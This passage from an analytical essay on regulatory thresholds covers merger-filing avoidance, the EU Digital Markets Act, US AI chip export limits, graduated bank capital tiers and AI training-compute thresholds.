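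The rule applies only if the real deal is reportable, which greatly limits its reach. FTC staff say that a buyer who purposely keeps a purchase below the threshold has done nothing wrong, because the real deal is also below it. The agencies can still challenge the purchase for harming competition, but without a filing they have to find it themselves.

Nvidia's deal with Groq, a maker of chips for running AI models, is a harder case. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and core engineers. The FTC has long treated nonexclusive licenses as outside the Act, which doesn't cover hiring either, so the companies apparently did not file. In March 2026, two senators suggested that the deal could be an avoidance device. HSF Kramer disagrees because Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others.

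The law firm is probably right about the current rule, because a license plus some hires isn't a disguised purchase if Groq really remains a separate business. The firm accepts that the answer could change if the license were exclusive in practice, for example because Groq closed down after granting it. The senators argued that few companies will want to license chip designs whose designers now work for Nvidia. If they are right, Nvidia got much of what a merger would have given it, and Rule 801.90 may not cover that.

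### The deals that still cluster below the line

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more mergers than expected just below the thresholds that trigger antitrust review. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), they attribute this to the filing rule because the cluster moved every year when the FTC changed the threshold. It also didn't appear among hotel and real-estate deals, which are exempt from filing, or around the following year's threshold. A general preference for certain prices, such as round numbers, could hardly explain this pattern, because those prices wouldn't move with the FTC's annual update.

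A seller needs a reason to accept a slightly lower price. In these deals, buyers more often paid entirely in cash, kept the target's chief executive, and extended the insurance that covers its directors against lawsuits. They also agreed to absorb larger losses before claiming against the sellers for broken promises. Earnouts, later payments that depend on how the business does, were also more common, and they give managers more freedom in valuing the deal.

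Suppose a company is worth $130 million in a year when the threshold is $126.4 million. The buyer pays $125 million and offers other terms worth $5 million, such as a job and an insurance policy. The stated price is below the threshold, although the sellers have received $130 million of value. The FTC staff's assurance about small purchases doesn't obviously cover this deal, but an investigator would have to value the job and the insurance policy to prove that the sellers received more than the threshold.

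The clustering shows that a purpose test permits a lot of avoidance. It doesn't show that Rule 801.90 is failing at its own task, since many of these deals may be lawful because the buyer really did pay less.

Some of that avoidance seems to do harm. The clustered deals more often joined direct competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few firms. Rivals' share prices rose when such deals became public, and in retail the prices of the products involved rose after the deals closed, as one would expect if the mergers had weakened competition. It's less clear that a filing would have prevented that harm. According to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, the agencies investigated only about 8.4% of deals up to $50 million above the threshold in fiscal year 2020, though they would presumably have investigated a larger share of mergers between close competitors.

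### Purpose tests in tax and platform law

Many countries have a general anti-abuse rule for tax, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of schemes even if they comply with every specific provision. The United Kingdom's version, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if it is reasonable to conclude that getting a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and the arrangement is abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax rules concerned. A judge must therefore allow a scheme that a sensible person could defend, even if the judge dislikes it.

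The tax authority must prove abuse and ask an independent panel for an opinion before it acts. In its first opinion, published in 2017, the panel considered it unreasonable for a company to pay its directors in gold bullion, which they promptly sold.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the large online platforms through which businesses reach their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it is very large and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. Article 13, which Prighter's *Anti-circumvention* reproduces, forbids a company to split its services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to avoid meeting these thresholds. The European Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of doing so. According to a Council of the EU document,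 negotiators extended the draft law's anti-circumvention provisions to cover attempts to avoid gatekeeper status.

| Rule | Who has to make the case | What they have to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger filings, Rule 801.90 | FTC and Justice Department | The parties chose the structure to avoid or delay filing, and the real deal was reportable | Penalties for failing to file |
| UK general anti-abuse rule | Tax authority | A tax advantage was a main purpose, and nobody could reasonably defend the arrangement | The tax is due, usually with a 60% penalty |
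| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | European Commission | The company split a service to stay below the user numbers | The split does not prevent designation |

All of these are milder than the US law on structuring cash, which makes the splitting itself a crime. Since Congress reversed *Ratzlaf*, a customer can be convicted without knowing that the splitting is illegal.

### Should the purpose count?

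Supporters of purpose tests argue that a threshold serves some aim. If someone chooses an arrangement because it defeats that aim, they think the reporting duty should apply to her as if she had not made the arrangement.

The hardware stores fit this well. The Act exists so that officials can examine large purchases before they happen. The companies signed five contracts to avoid that examination, and the buyer owns all twenty stores by the end of the week.

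Now suppose the buyer takes only sixteen stores, for $48 million, because the next four would push the price over the threshold. Her purpose is just as clear, but it's harder to say that she has defeated Congress's aim. Congress wanted to catch harmful mergers and leave small ones alone, and it set the threshold as a compromise between the two. It decided to leave a $48 million purchase alone. The argument works only if "the aim" means the whole compromise, and a buyer who really stays below the threshold doesn't defeat that compromise.

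Even when the buyer with five contracts has defeated the rule's aim, her motive matters because a purpose test spares buyers who weren't trying to avoid the rule. A rule that treated all purchases from the same seller within a year as one would catch a buyer who tried ten stores in January, liked them and came back for the other ten in June. A purpose test can also reach schemes that nobody had thought of when it was written, which an aggregation rule can't do.

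The drawback of purpose tests is that officials have to find out why people did things. Companies can keep their reasons out of emails, and a good lawyer can supply a respectable second reason for most structures. The FTC staff's question helps because it is about where the benefit came from, and an outsider could check Toshiba's year-end date without knowing anyone's motives. The question doesn't help much when a company had several reasons, any of which would have been enough.

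Showing that someone dodged a duty also doesn't settle whether the duty should apply, because people need to be able to tell in advance what the law requires, particularly when there are penalties. In 2003, FTC staff advised that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device. A company worth $140 million could, for example, pay $20 million to its shareholders just before a sale, leaving the buyer to pay $120 million. The FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* later withdrew the advice and said that such dividends could count. The new view makes sense because the sellers end up with $140 million either way. But companies had planned around the old advice, and they can't tell from the new view which dividends are safe.

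Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards suggests using a rule for frequent behaviour and a standard for rare, varied behaviour, because it isn't worth settling every unusual case in advance. Strange merger structures are rare, so a purpose test seems to suit them. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach adds that odd transactions won't stay rare under a pure system of rules. If one escapes tax, people will start using it, so lawmakers have to write a provision for it, then for the next one, and the rules grow more complicated. An anti-abuse standard lets the rules stay simple, because exploiting a gap in them no longer avoids the tax.

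This argument is strong, and it applies to thresholds as well as to tax. It implies that most people would never face the purpose test, because they would stop looking for exceptions. The bunching of mergers partly tests this idea, with mixed results. Deals still cluster below the line, but mostly through lower prices, which Rule 801.90 allows, and the store-by-store trick in the FTC's example does not appear in the evidence.

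The legal philosopher Leo Katz doubts that working around a rule's form defeats anything. He argues in *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) that how someone brings about a result often matters morally. Most people think it is worse to lie to a friend than to mislead him with a carefully chosen truth, even if he ends up with the same false belief. Someone who picks her words to avoid lying has avoided lying. On this view, a person who rearranges her affairs to fall outside a rule may likewise be respecting it. HSF Kramer makes a more practical version of the point about merger filings, citing Judge Learned Hand, who held that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible.

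Katz's argument is most convincing when the person has done something different from what the rule covers. Licensing a technology, for example, differs from buying the company because other firms can license it too. The argument is less convincing for the five contracts, which differ from one contract only in the paperwork. Dollar thresholds also carry little moral weight of their own. Nobody thinks a merger becomes a different kind of act at $126.4 million, the way many people think a lie differs in kind from a half-truth. Still, the intuition behind Katz's argument is old, and the Supreme Court sided with it in the 1873 case of the two $10 checks.

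A purpose test is therefore easiest to defend when officials must also show that the real arrangement is above the threshold. Rule 801.90 and the British tax rule both require more than a bad motive. The cash-structuring offence does not, which is largely why people can go to prison for structuring money they earned honestly.

### Designating a firm below the threshold

A firm can be below a threshold for innocent reasons and still pose the problem the law is meant to address. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and has a lasting position or soon will. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company tried to avoid the thresholds. A company above the thresholds can also argue that it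 isn't a gatekeeper, as Microsoft successfully did for its search engine, Bing.

The Commission used the power on Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024. The system had eleven times the required number of business users, but slightly too few consumers. The Commission found that both groups were locked in, and that consumer numbers would probably rise. Its investigation took almost eight months, whereas a company that meets the numerical thresholds gets a decision within 45 working days.

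Companies have also argued that one service is really several, a claim that Caratozzolo discusses in *The Digital Markets Act in action*. Apple told the Commission that it had three Safari browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the Act's size thresholds. The Commission decided that people use all three for the same purpose and counted them as one. It did not need to ask whether Apple had divided its browser to avoid the Act, which would have been hard to show because the versions had existed for years.

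The European Commission reported that, by the end of 2025, the Act covered seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services. That year, Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods, became the first service removed because it no longer met the numerical thresholds. Its owner, Meta, had taken steps against businesses selling there, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024.

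This looks like a firm shrinking to fit under a threshold, and Article 13 doesn't clearly apply, because Meta didn't divide anything. But the Act exists to protect businesses that depend on a platform, and a marketplace with few business sellers isn't much of a gateway for them. The sellers who had to leave may disagree, since the threshold gave Meta a reason to remove them and they lost their protection as a result.

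A designation power makes it less worthwhile to stay just below a threshold. The firm in the earlier example would face $40,000 a year in costs from its fiftieth employee and earn $5,000 from each extra worker, so it gains by staying at 49 if it would otherwise have hired up to seven more people. If the regulator would designate a share p of the firms just below the threshold, staying there saves only (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of the duties. With p at one half, the average saving is $20,000, and the firm gains by staying at 49 only if it would otherwise have hired at most three more people.

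A power to designate works only if firms believe they are likely to be designated. One operating system designated in almost eight months is a low rate, and a regulator with a small staff will probably reserve the power for prominent cases. A company just below the line also can't be sure whether the duties will reach it, and it has reason to lobby the people who decide. This uncertainty is less harmful than under a purpose test, because the duties begin only after designation, with six months to comply. The company faces no penalty for the time it spent below the line. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over AI models below its compute threshold.

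### Chips built to fit the limits

A government can also change the measure instead of acting against the avoider. The clearest example is the limit on AI chips that American companies may sell to China without a license.

In October 2022, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the Affiliates Rule, required a license for chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the number of operations a chip performs, in trillions a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

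The limit applied only to chips that met both conditions, as Nvidia's A100 did. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, Euronews (2022) reported. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the rule was public, but the government had told Nvidia in August that the A100 would need a license.

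Nvidia hid nothing, and the A800's connections to other chips really were slower, so this case was closer to the buyer who takes sixteen stores than to the five contracts. But slower connections mattered less than BIS had assumed. BIS concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips not covered by the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those that were.

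The revised limits took effect in November 2023 and dropped connection speed. A score of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a license, which caught the A800 and the similar H800, chips that the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) describes as "tailor-made for China". BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips that score at least 1,600 need a license if their density is 5.92 or more.

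The density test is meant to stop customers from buying more, smaller chips and combining them. A chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If it is cut into three, each piece scores 1,600 on about 267 square millimetres, so the density is still 6 and all three need a license. Similarly, splitting a firm doesn't change the total cost of a duty that is proportional to its size. The density test doesn't apply to scores below 1,600, so four pieces scoring 1,200 each would escape, though the customer would have to connect more chips to do the same work.

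BIS put a tier below the main limit, and this tier works like a designation power for chips just under the line. Chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, can go to China only if the exporter notifies the government first. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether to require a license, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

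Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. Both figures were just low enough to avoid even the notification requirement.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate between chips (GB/s) | License needed under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? | After April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes | Yes |
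| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No | Yes |

The H20 was weak at calculation but could read its memory faster than the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia couldn't sell to China. The 2023 limits didn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

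That loss is another form of the legal-certainty objection. Nvidia had built a product to a published limit, and the limit stopped protecting it. A company that designs a chip to sit just under a security limit should arguably expect the limit to move, but the more often it moves, the less reason companies have to build to it, and a limit that nobody trusts loses much of the advantage of being a clear number.

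The government then loosened the limits for political reasons. It signalled in the summer of 2025 that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce, Fortune (2025) reported. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed, covering chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a license, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming they will deny them.

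The 2026 rule also leaves little reason to design a chip just for China. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exporters may send China no more than half as many as they ship to American customers. A chip designed only for China would have no American customers, so its quota would be zero. Exporters must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before shipment. BIS does not have to prove why a company designed a chip as it did to enforce these conditions.

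In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, and its forecasts included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

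Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that their subsidiaries need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Companies could also rent computing power from someone else's data center abroad. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip restrictions through remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule covers the data centers and also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

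The chip limits are numerical, but the November rule's test for data centers is whether they provide "significant" computing power. A data center can't plan its sales to fall just below that threshold, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the chip limits. It also can't look up whether a modest contract with a Chinese customer will require a license, so cautious operators may turn away customers BIS never meant to exclude.

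## Graduated obligations instead of a cliff edge

Graduated obligations make a threshold less burdensome to cross by introducing duties gradually instead of all at once. With them, lawmakers can keep the number rather than leave it vague, as the November rule on data centers does.

Suppose a set of duties costs a bank $9 million a year and begins at $50 billion in assets. A regulator could phase in the duties in steps, with $3 million of the cost starting at $50 billion, another $3 million at $100 billion and the rest at $250 billion. A sliding scale would instead add about $90,000 for every extra $1 billion in assets until the bank reached $150 billion. Sliding scales suit duties that can be set at any amount, such as holding capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Stress tests can't be scaled as finely, although a bank can take them less often.

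A phase-in period keeps the single threshold and spreads the duties over time. The bank might have to meet a third of them in the first year after crossing, two thirds in the second and all of them from the third. This lowers the cliff edge only slightly. At 10% interest, duties that cost $9 million a year indefinitely have a present cost of about $90 million. The phase-in saves $6 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, worth about $8 million today, so the bank still faces more than 90% of the original cost. A phase-in gives a bank time to build its systems, but a bank that meant to stay below the threshold permanently would probably still do so.

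Averaging over time changes only the measure. The Dodd-Frank stress test, for example, depended on a bank's average assets over four quarters.

### Why smaller steps waste less

A simple model shows what steps can and can't do. Suppose every bank has a size it would choose if there were no rule, and loses a·x² a year if it stays x below that size, so the first bit of shrinking costs almost nothing and each further bit costs more. Alvero and colleagues made a similar assumption when they estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank thresholds. Suppose also that banks are spread evenly by size, averaging one per $1 billion, and that duties costing C a year start at a single threshold.

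A bank that would otherwise be x above the threshold will shrink to it if a·x² is less than C, so every bank less than √(C/a) above the threshold shrinks. If x is in billions of dollars, C is $9 million and a is $1 million, every bank less than $3 billion above the threshold shrinks.

A bank that wanted to be just over the threshold hardly shrinks, while one that wanted to be $3 billion over shrinks by all of it. The average is $1.5 billion, so the three banks in that range shrink by $4.5 billion in total. In general, total shrinkage is C/(2a) for each unit of density. The profit that the banks give up by shrinking is:

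(a/3) × (C/a)^(3/2)

In this example, it comes to $9 million a year.

If the same duties were divided into nine steps of $1 million each, at thresholds at least $1 billion apart, only banks within $1 billion above a threshold would have a reason to shrink.

| | One threshold | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that shrink | 3 | 9 |
| Most that any bank shrinks | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Total shrinkage | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
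| Profit lost by shrinking | $9 million | $3 million |

Splitting one threshold into n steps makes √n times as many banks shrink. Total shrinkage stays the same, but total lost profit falls by a factor of √n. With nine steps, nine banks shrink instead of three, but each shrinks a third as much on average, and together they lose a third as much profit.

A sliding scale does slightly better. If the duties cost $1 million more for each extra $1 billion over a range of $9 billion, most banks in the range stop $500 million short of the size they want. The lost profit falls to about $2.2 million, but total shrinkage is still $4.5 billion. Researchers would find hardly any bunching, because nearly every bank would shrink by the same amount. A smooth distribution of sizes therefore does not prove that a rule has no effect on growth.

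The result about total shrinkage depends on a firm's loss growing with the square of its shortfall. The owner of the 49-person firm instead lost the same $5,000 for every worker she didn't hire. If every firm lost that much per worker, and one firm wanted to be each size, a $40,000 duty starting at 50 employees would keep seven firms from growing and prevent 28 hires. Four well-spaced steps of $10,000 would each stop one firm from hiring one worker, preventing four hires in total. Steps therefore reduce total shrinkage when each lost worker costs the firm the same, and leave it unchanged when the last bit of growth is worth almost nothing. Real firms are probably somewhere between the two.

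The model also assumes that duties divide neatly, which they may not. Much of the cost of compliance is a compliance department and a reporting system, and a bank needs both at the first step. If that step cost $5 million and eight later ones cost $0.5 million each, the lost profit would be about $4.7 million instead of $3 million, which is still about half the loss from a single threshold.

Most importantly, the model treats the duties only as a burden. If a regulator puts the new steps above the old threshold, banks between the old threshold and the new steps have lighter duties than before, and the model ignores any harm that results. If some steps are below the old threshold, banks that had no duties now have some. The model also leaves out splitting and misreporting.

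### The 2019 bank tiers

In 2019, US regulators sorted large banks into tiers, replacing a single threshold with graduated obligations. Under Dodd-Frank, the strictest rules had begun at $50 billion in assets. Since 2020, banks with less than $100 billion have been outside the tiers, and obligations have increased at three sizes above that.

| Bank | The Fed's stress test | Other duties that begin or tighten |
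|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Every two years | Liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Every year | The bank's own stress test every two years, a further limit on borrowing, tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion or more | Every year | Its own test every year, and market losses on bonds it might sell must count against its capital |
| Global systemically important bank | Every year | A capital surcharge, a stricter borrowing limit and a minimum amount of debt that can absorb losses |

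Total assets determine the tier for most banks, but large cross-border business or heavy use of short-term funding can move a bank up. A bank with $150 billion in assets and $80 billion of cross-border business falls under the rules for $700 billion banks, because the threshold for cross-border business is $75 billion.

The best evidence on the tiers comes from *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. It uses quarterly data from 2016 to 2023 to compare bank sizes before and after the $50 billion threshold was removed. Among banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets, about 75% of observations before the change were below $50 billion, compared with the half expected from an even spread. After the change, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

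Banks began to bunch below the new thresholds instead. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly by size, but after the change the number at around $90 billion rose sharply. The shift at $250 billion was smaller. Siedlarek and Wang suggest this is because a bank takes on wholly new duties at $100 billion, whereas at $250 billion it mostly has to do the same things more often. A bank that crosses $250 billion also faces an extra capital buffer that regulators can switch on in a boom, but US regulators have never done so.

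Very few banks are near the upper thresholds. Four banks grew past $100 billion before the change and five afterwards, while the number growing past $250 billion rose from two to four. Only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets at any time from 2020 to 2023, too few to study the $700 billion threshold.

These results are a better test of removing a threshold than of dividing one into steps. The model compares two arrangements of the same duties, but the 2019 framework also cut the duties, and a bank with $60 billion in assets no longer faced the large-bank rules at all. That change should reduce bunching at $50 billion whether or not steps work. Pandemic relief payments, which swelled bank deposits, and inflation, which raised the dollar value of assets, may also have contributed to the doubling of crossings there.

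The new bunching at $100 billion fits the model, which predicts that banks will still shrink to stay below each step. But the data are quarterly, like Morgan and Yang's, so a handful of banks could produce the whole pattern. It is also slightly odd that the banks gathered at $90 billion rather than $99 billion, though they may have been leaving room for an unexpected rush of deposits.

The step at $100 billion may still be steep. Banks say it can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance staff, risk systems and reporting, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's account of a Reuters report. Alvero and colleagues' estimate for the old $50 billion threshold is far lower, at about $1 million. If the banks are even roughly right, the reform moved a good part of the old cliff edge from $50 billion to $100 billion instead of spreading it evenly over three sizes.

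### Narrower bands for the largest banks

The top tier is divided into smaller steps. Eight US banks count as global systemically important banks, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the whole financial system. Each must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, equal to a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The percentage depends on a score based on measures such as the bank's size, complexity and ties to other financial firms.

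Banks calculate the score in two ways, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. The first compares the bank with other large banks around the world, under a method agreed by the Basel Committee, a group of national regulators. The second is American and also counts reliance on short-term funding. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks face a higher surcharge under the American method.

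Both methods currently use bands 100 points wide, and the surcharge usually rises by half a percentage point from one band to the next. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, one extra point at the top of a band therefore means another $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), reports that scores under the American method tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at the end of the year.

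The proposal would narrow the American method's bands to 20 points and the steps to a tenth of a percentage point.

| Score under the American method | Surcharge now | Surcharge under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Moving from 329 to 330 points would then raise the trillion-dollar bank's capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion. In the model, dividing each step into five cuts the lost profit by a bit more than half.

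Narrower bands would also give banks in the middle of a band more reason to lower their scores. A bank with a score of 280 now has to cut it by 51 points to reach the next band down, and it can add 49 without raising its surcharge. Under the proposal, a cut of 11 points would lower the surcharge. This matters because the surcharge is partly meant to encourage banks to become less dangerous to others.

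The proposal would leave two kinds of large step in place. The Basel method would keep its 100-point bands, because the Fed wants to stay in line with other countries. If the rest of the proposal lowers American scores, the Basel method could determine the surcharge for more banks, and those banks would face its half-percentage-point steps. A bank also becomes systemically important only when its Basel score reaches 130, and it then owes a surcharge of at least 1%, ten times the size of the proposed steps above that threshold.

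Even with narrower bands, a bank can lower its score by cutting back for one day, because many of the measures in the score are taken only on 31 December. A bank that has $50 trillion of derivatives contracts all year and reduces them to $40 trillion on New Year's Eve is scored on $40 trillion. The Federal Reserve cites research that the largest US banks cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks do, and that year-end cuts can disrupt some financial markets.

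Under the proposal, the eight banks would report averages instead. They would average derivatives, trading securities and dealings with other financial firms over every business day, since those are the easiest to change quickly. To save work, they would average monthly figures for assets that are hard to value or slow to move. The bank in the example would then report almost exactly $50 trillion.

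Large banks that are not yet systemically important would have to average only four quarter-end figures. The Fed argues that they have less reason to manage their scores and less capacity to report daily data. That is true of most of them, but a bank with a score of 128 has more to gain than most of the eight from low figures on those four days, because it is avoiding the 1% step.

The Fed has not finished the rule. According to EconoTimes, Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish it shortly, but she gave no date.

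### More thresholds to manage

Dividing one threshold into several gives firms more places to bunch and more numbers to watch. In the model, nine steps led nine banks, rather than three, to adjust their size. But the model also gives a reason this may not matter much. Staying below a threshold takes planning, and a bank won't spend $1 million a year to avoid a $1 million step. If planning is expensive, small steps may lead fewer banks to adjust their size.

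Lobbying is a harder problem. In *Regulatory Tripwires*, an ICLE white paper on compliance cliffs, Zywicki (2026) argues that once regulators draw a line, the firms near it have strong reasons to lobby to move, keep or exploit it. Every extra step creates another such group of firms. According to 证券时报, Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Fed was considering raising the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion and a lower one from $100 billion to about $150 billion. The first change would most benefit the four banks closest to $700 billion, including U.S. Bancorp and Capital One. A banker quoted in the report said it would help large lenders compete with the country's four biggest consumer banks.

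Lawyers and analysts also expected the higher thresholds to prompt mergers that banks had been delaying. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in ten years. Many things can delay a merger, but if the lawyers are right, banks still wait below a threshold until a large enough deal comes along, despite the tiers.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the slow phase-in

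A more serious objection is that tiers leave mid-sized firms with duties that are too light. Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, so the old $50 billion threshold would have covered it. Under the tiers, the stricter rules didn't begin until $100 billion. The bank passed that size around the end of 2020 and had about $211 billion a year later. The stress-test requirement was phased in, so the bank's first supervisory test was not due until 2024. The bank failed in March 2023 after a run on its deposits.

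It had also been able to leave market losses on some of its bonds out of its capital, as banks with less than $700 billion in assets may do. Those losses were a large part of what frightened its customers.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published its own review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, then its head of supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors for acting slowly on the problems they found. It also concluded that the tiers had lowered standards and made the rules more complex. Barr thought stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, though they would probably have made it more resilient. Bowman has since said an outside analysis is under way, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*.

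Zywicki draws a different lesson from the failure, that asset size is an imperfect proxy for risk. That is true in general, but this bank is a poor example. It crossed the threshold more than two years before it failed, and the phase-in then postponed the most demanding test. Its failure is stronger evidence against long phase-ins than against using size to measure risk.

A phase-in of several years suits a bank that drifts over a threshold and stays near it, but not one that doubles in size in a year. Regulators could end the phase-in early for a bank that keeps growing, say once it is 50% above the threshold. For a $100 billion threshold, that point would be $150 billion, which Silicon Valley Bank reached during 2021. This rule would create another, smaller threshold, and a bank might slow its growth to keep its phase-in, but slower growth at such a bank isn't obviously bad.

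### Is tailoring just deregulation?

Regulators call fitting duties to a bank's size "tailoring", and critics suspect the term is a euphemism for weakening the rules. The suspicion is fair for 2019, when the new framework cut requirements for all but the very largest banks. But graduated obligations don't have to weaken the rules. A regulator could divide existing duties into steps and place some of them below the old threshold, so that the total burden stayed about the same.

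The March 2026 proposal contains both kinds of change. The narrower bands are close to neutral, since a bank in the middle of a present band would have the same surcharge and one near the top would have a higher one. Other parts of the proposal would lower the scores. The Fed would divide most of the weights in the American method by 1.2, so that 360 points from those measures would become 300. Its reason is that scores had risen with the economy and not with the danger the banks posed. It would also reduce the share of the total score that comes from short-term funding from about 29% to 20%.

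The Fed approved this and its other capital proposals by six votes to one, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. An official estimated that together they would reduce the capital banks must hold by $20 billion to $21 billion. Barr voted against them, calling the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". But he also said the Fed could refine the surcharge without materially weakening the capital rules, which suggests he objected to the level of capital rather than the narrower bands.

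A graduated reform is deregulation if it shrinks most firms' duties, however many steps it has. One can check this by comparing each firm's duties before and after the change, holding its size and behaviour fixed. Deregulation may still be a good idea if the old duties were excessive, but it has to be justified on that ground, rather than by the need to remove the cliff edge.

### Steps still reward splitting

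Graduated duties reduce the reward for splitting a firm but don't remove it. In the earlier example, duties costing $1 million a year began above 50 employees, and a second company cost $300,000 a year to run. Suppose the law instead added the duties in ten steps of $100,000 a year, the first above 50 employees, the second above 60, and so on. A 90-person firm would be subject to four steps, costing $400,000 a year. Dividing into two companies of 45 would save it $100,000 a year after the cost of the second company, compared with $700,000 under the single threshold. Firms with 80 or fewer employees would no longer gain from splitting.

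A 90-person firm that splits into two companies still gains, because both companies use the exempt range. Graduated obligations therefore need an aggregation rule too, although fewer firms will try to get around it.

The evidence from banks can't show how much splitting would remain, because US law already adds together all the banks that one parent company owns. Banks and other companies have used contracts to get around this rule. Zywicki says the cap on debit-card fees encouraged partnerships between banks and financial-technology companies that were designed largely to avoid the cap. A payments app can issue its cards through a bank below the threshold and share the higher fees, however many customers the app has. A gradual cap based on each bank's assets would preserve most of that advantage. To remove it, the law would have to count the app's cards across all its partner banks.

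## What counts towards a training-compute threshold

Laws that regulate AI models by training compute set a threshold, measured in operations. These laws can miss some activity, and a developer close to the threshold has a strong incentive to dispute which operations count towards it.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) took more than that to train, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers. The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Since August 2026, the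 Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10^26, the figure in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. New York adopted the same definition in March 2026, when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

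There is no federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, would restore that figure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, so a threshold in any of them would affect which models can be blocked as well as who files a report.

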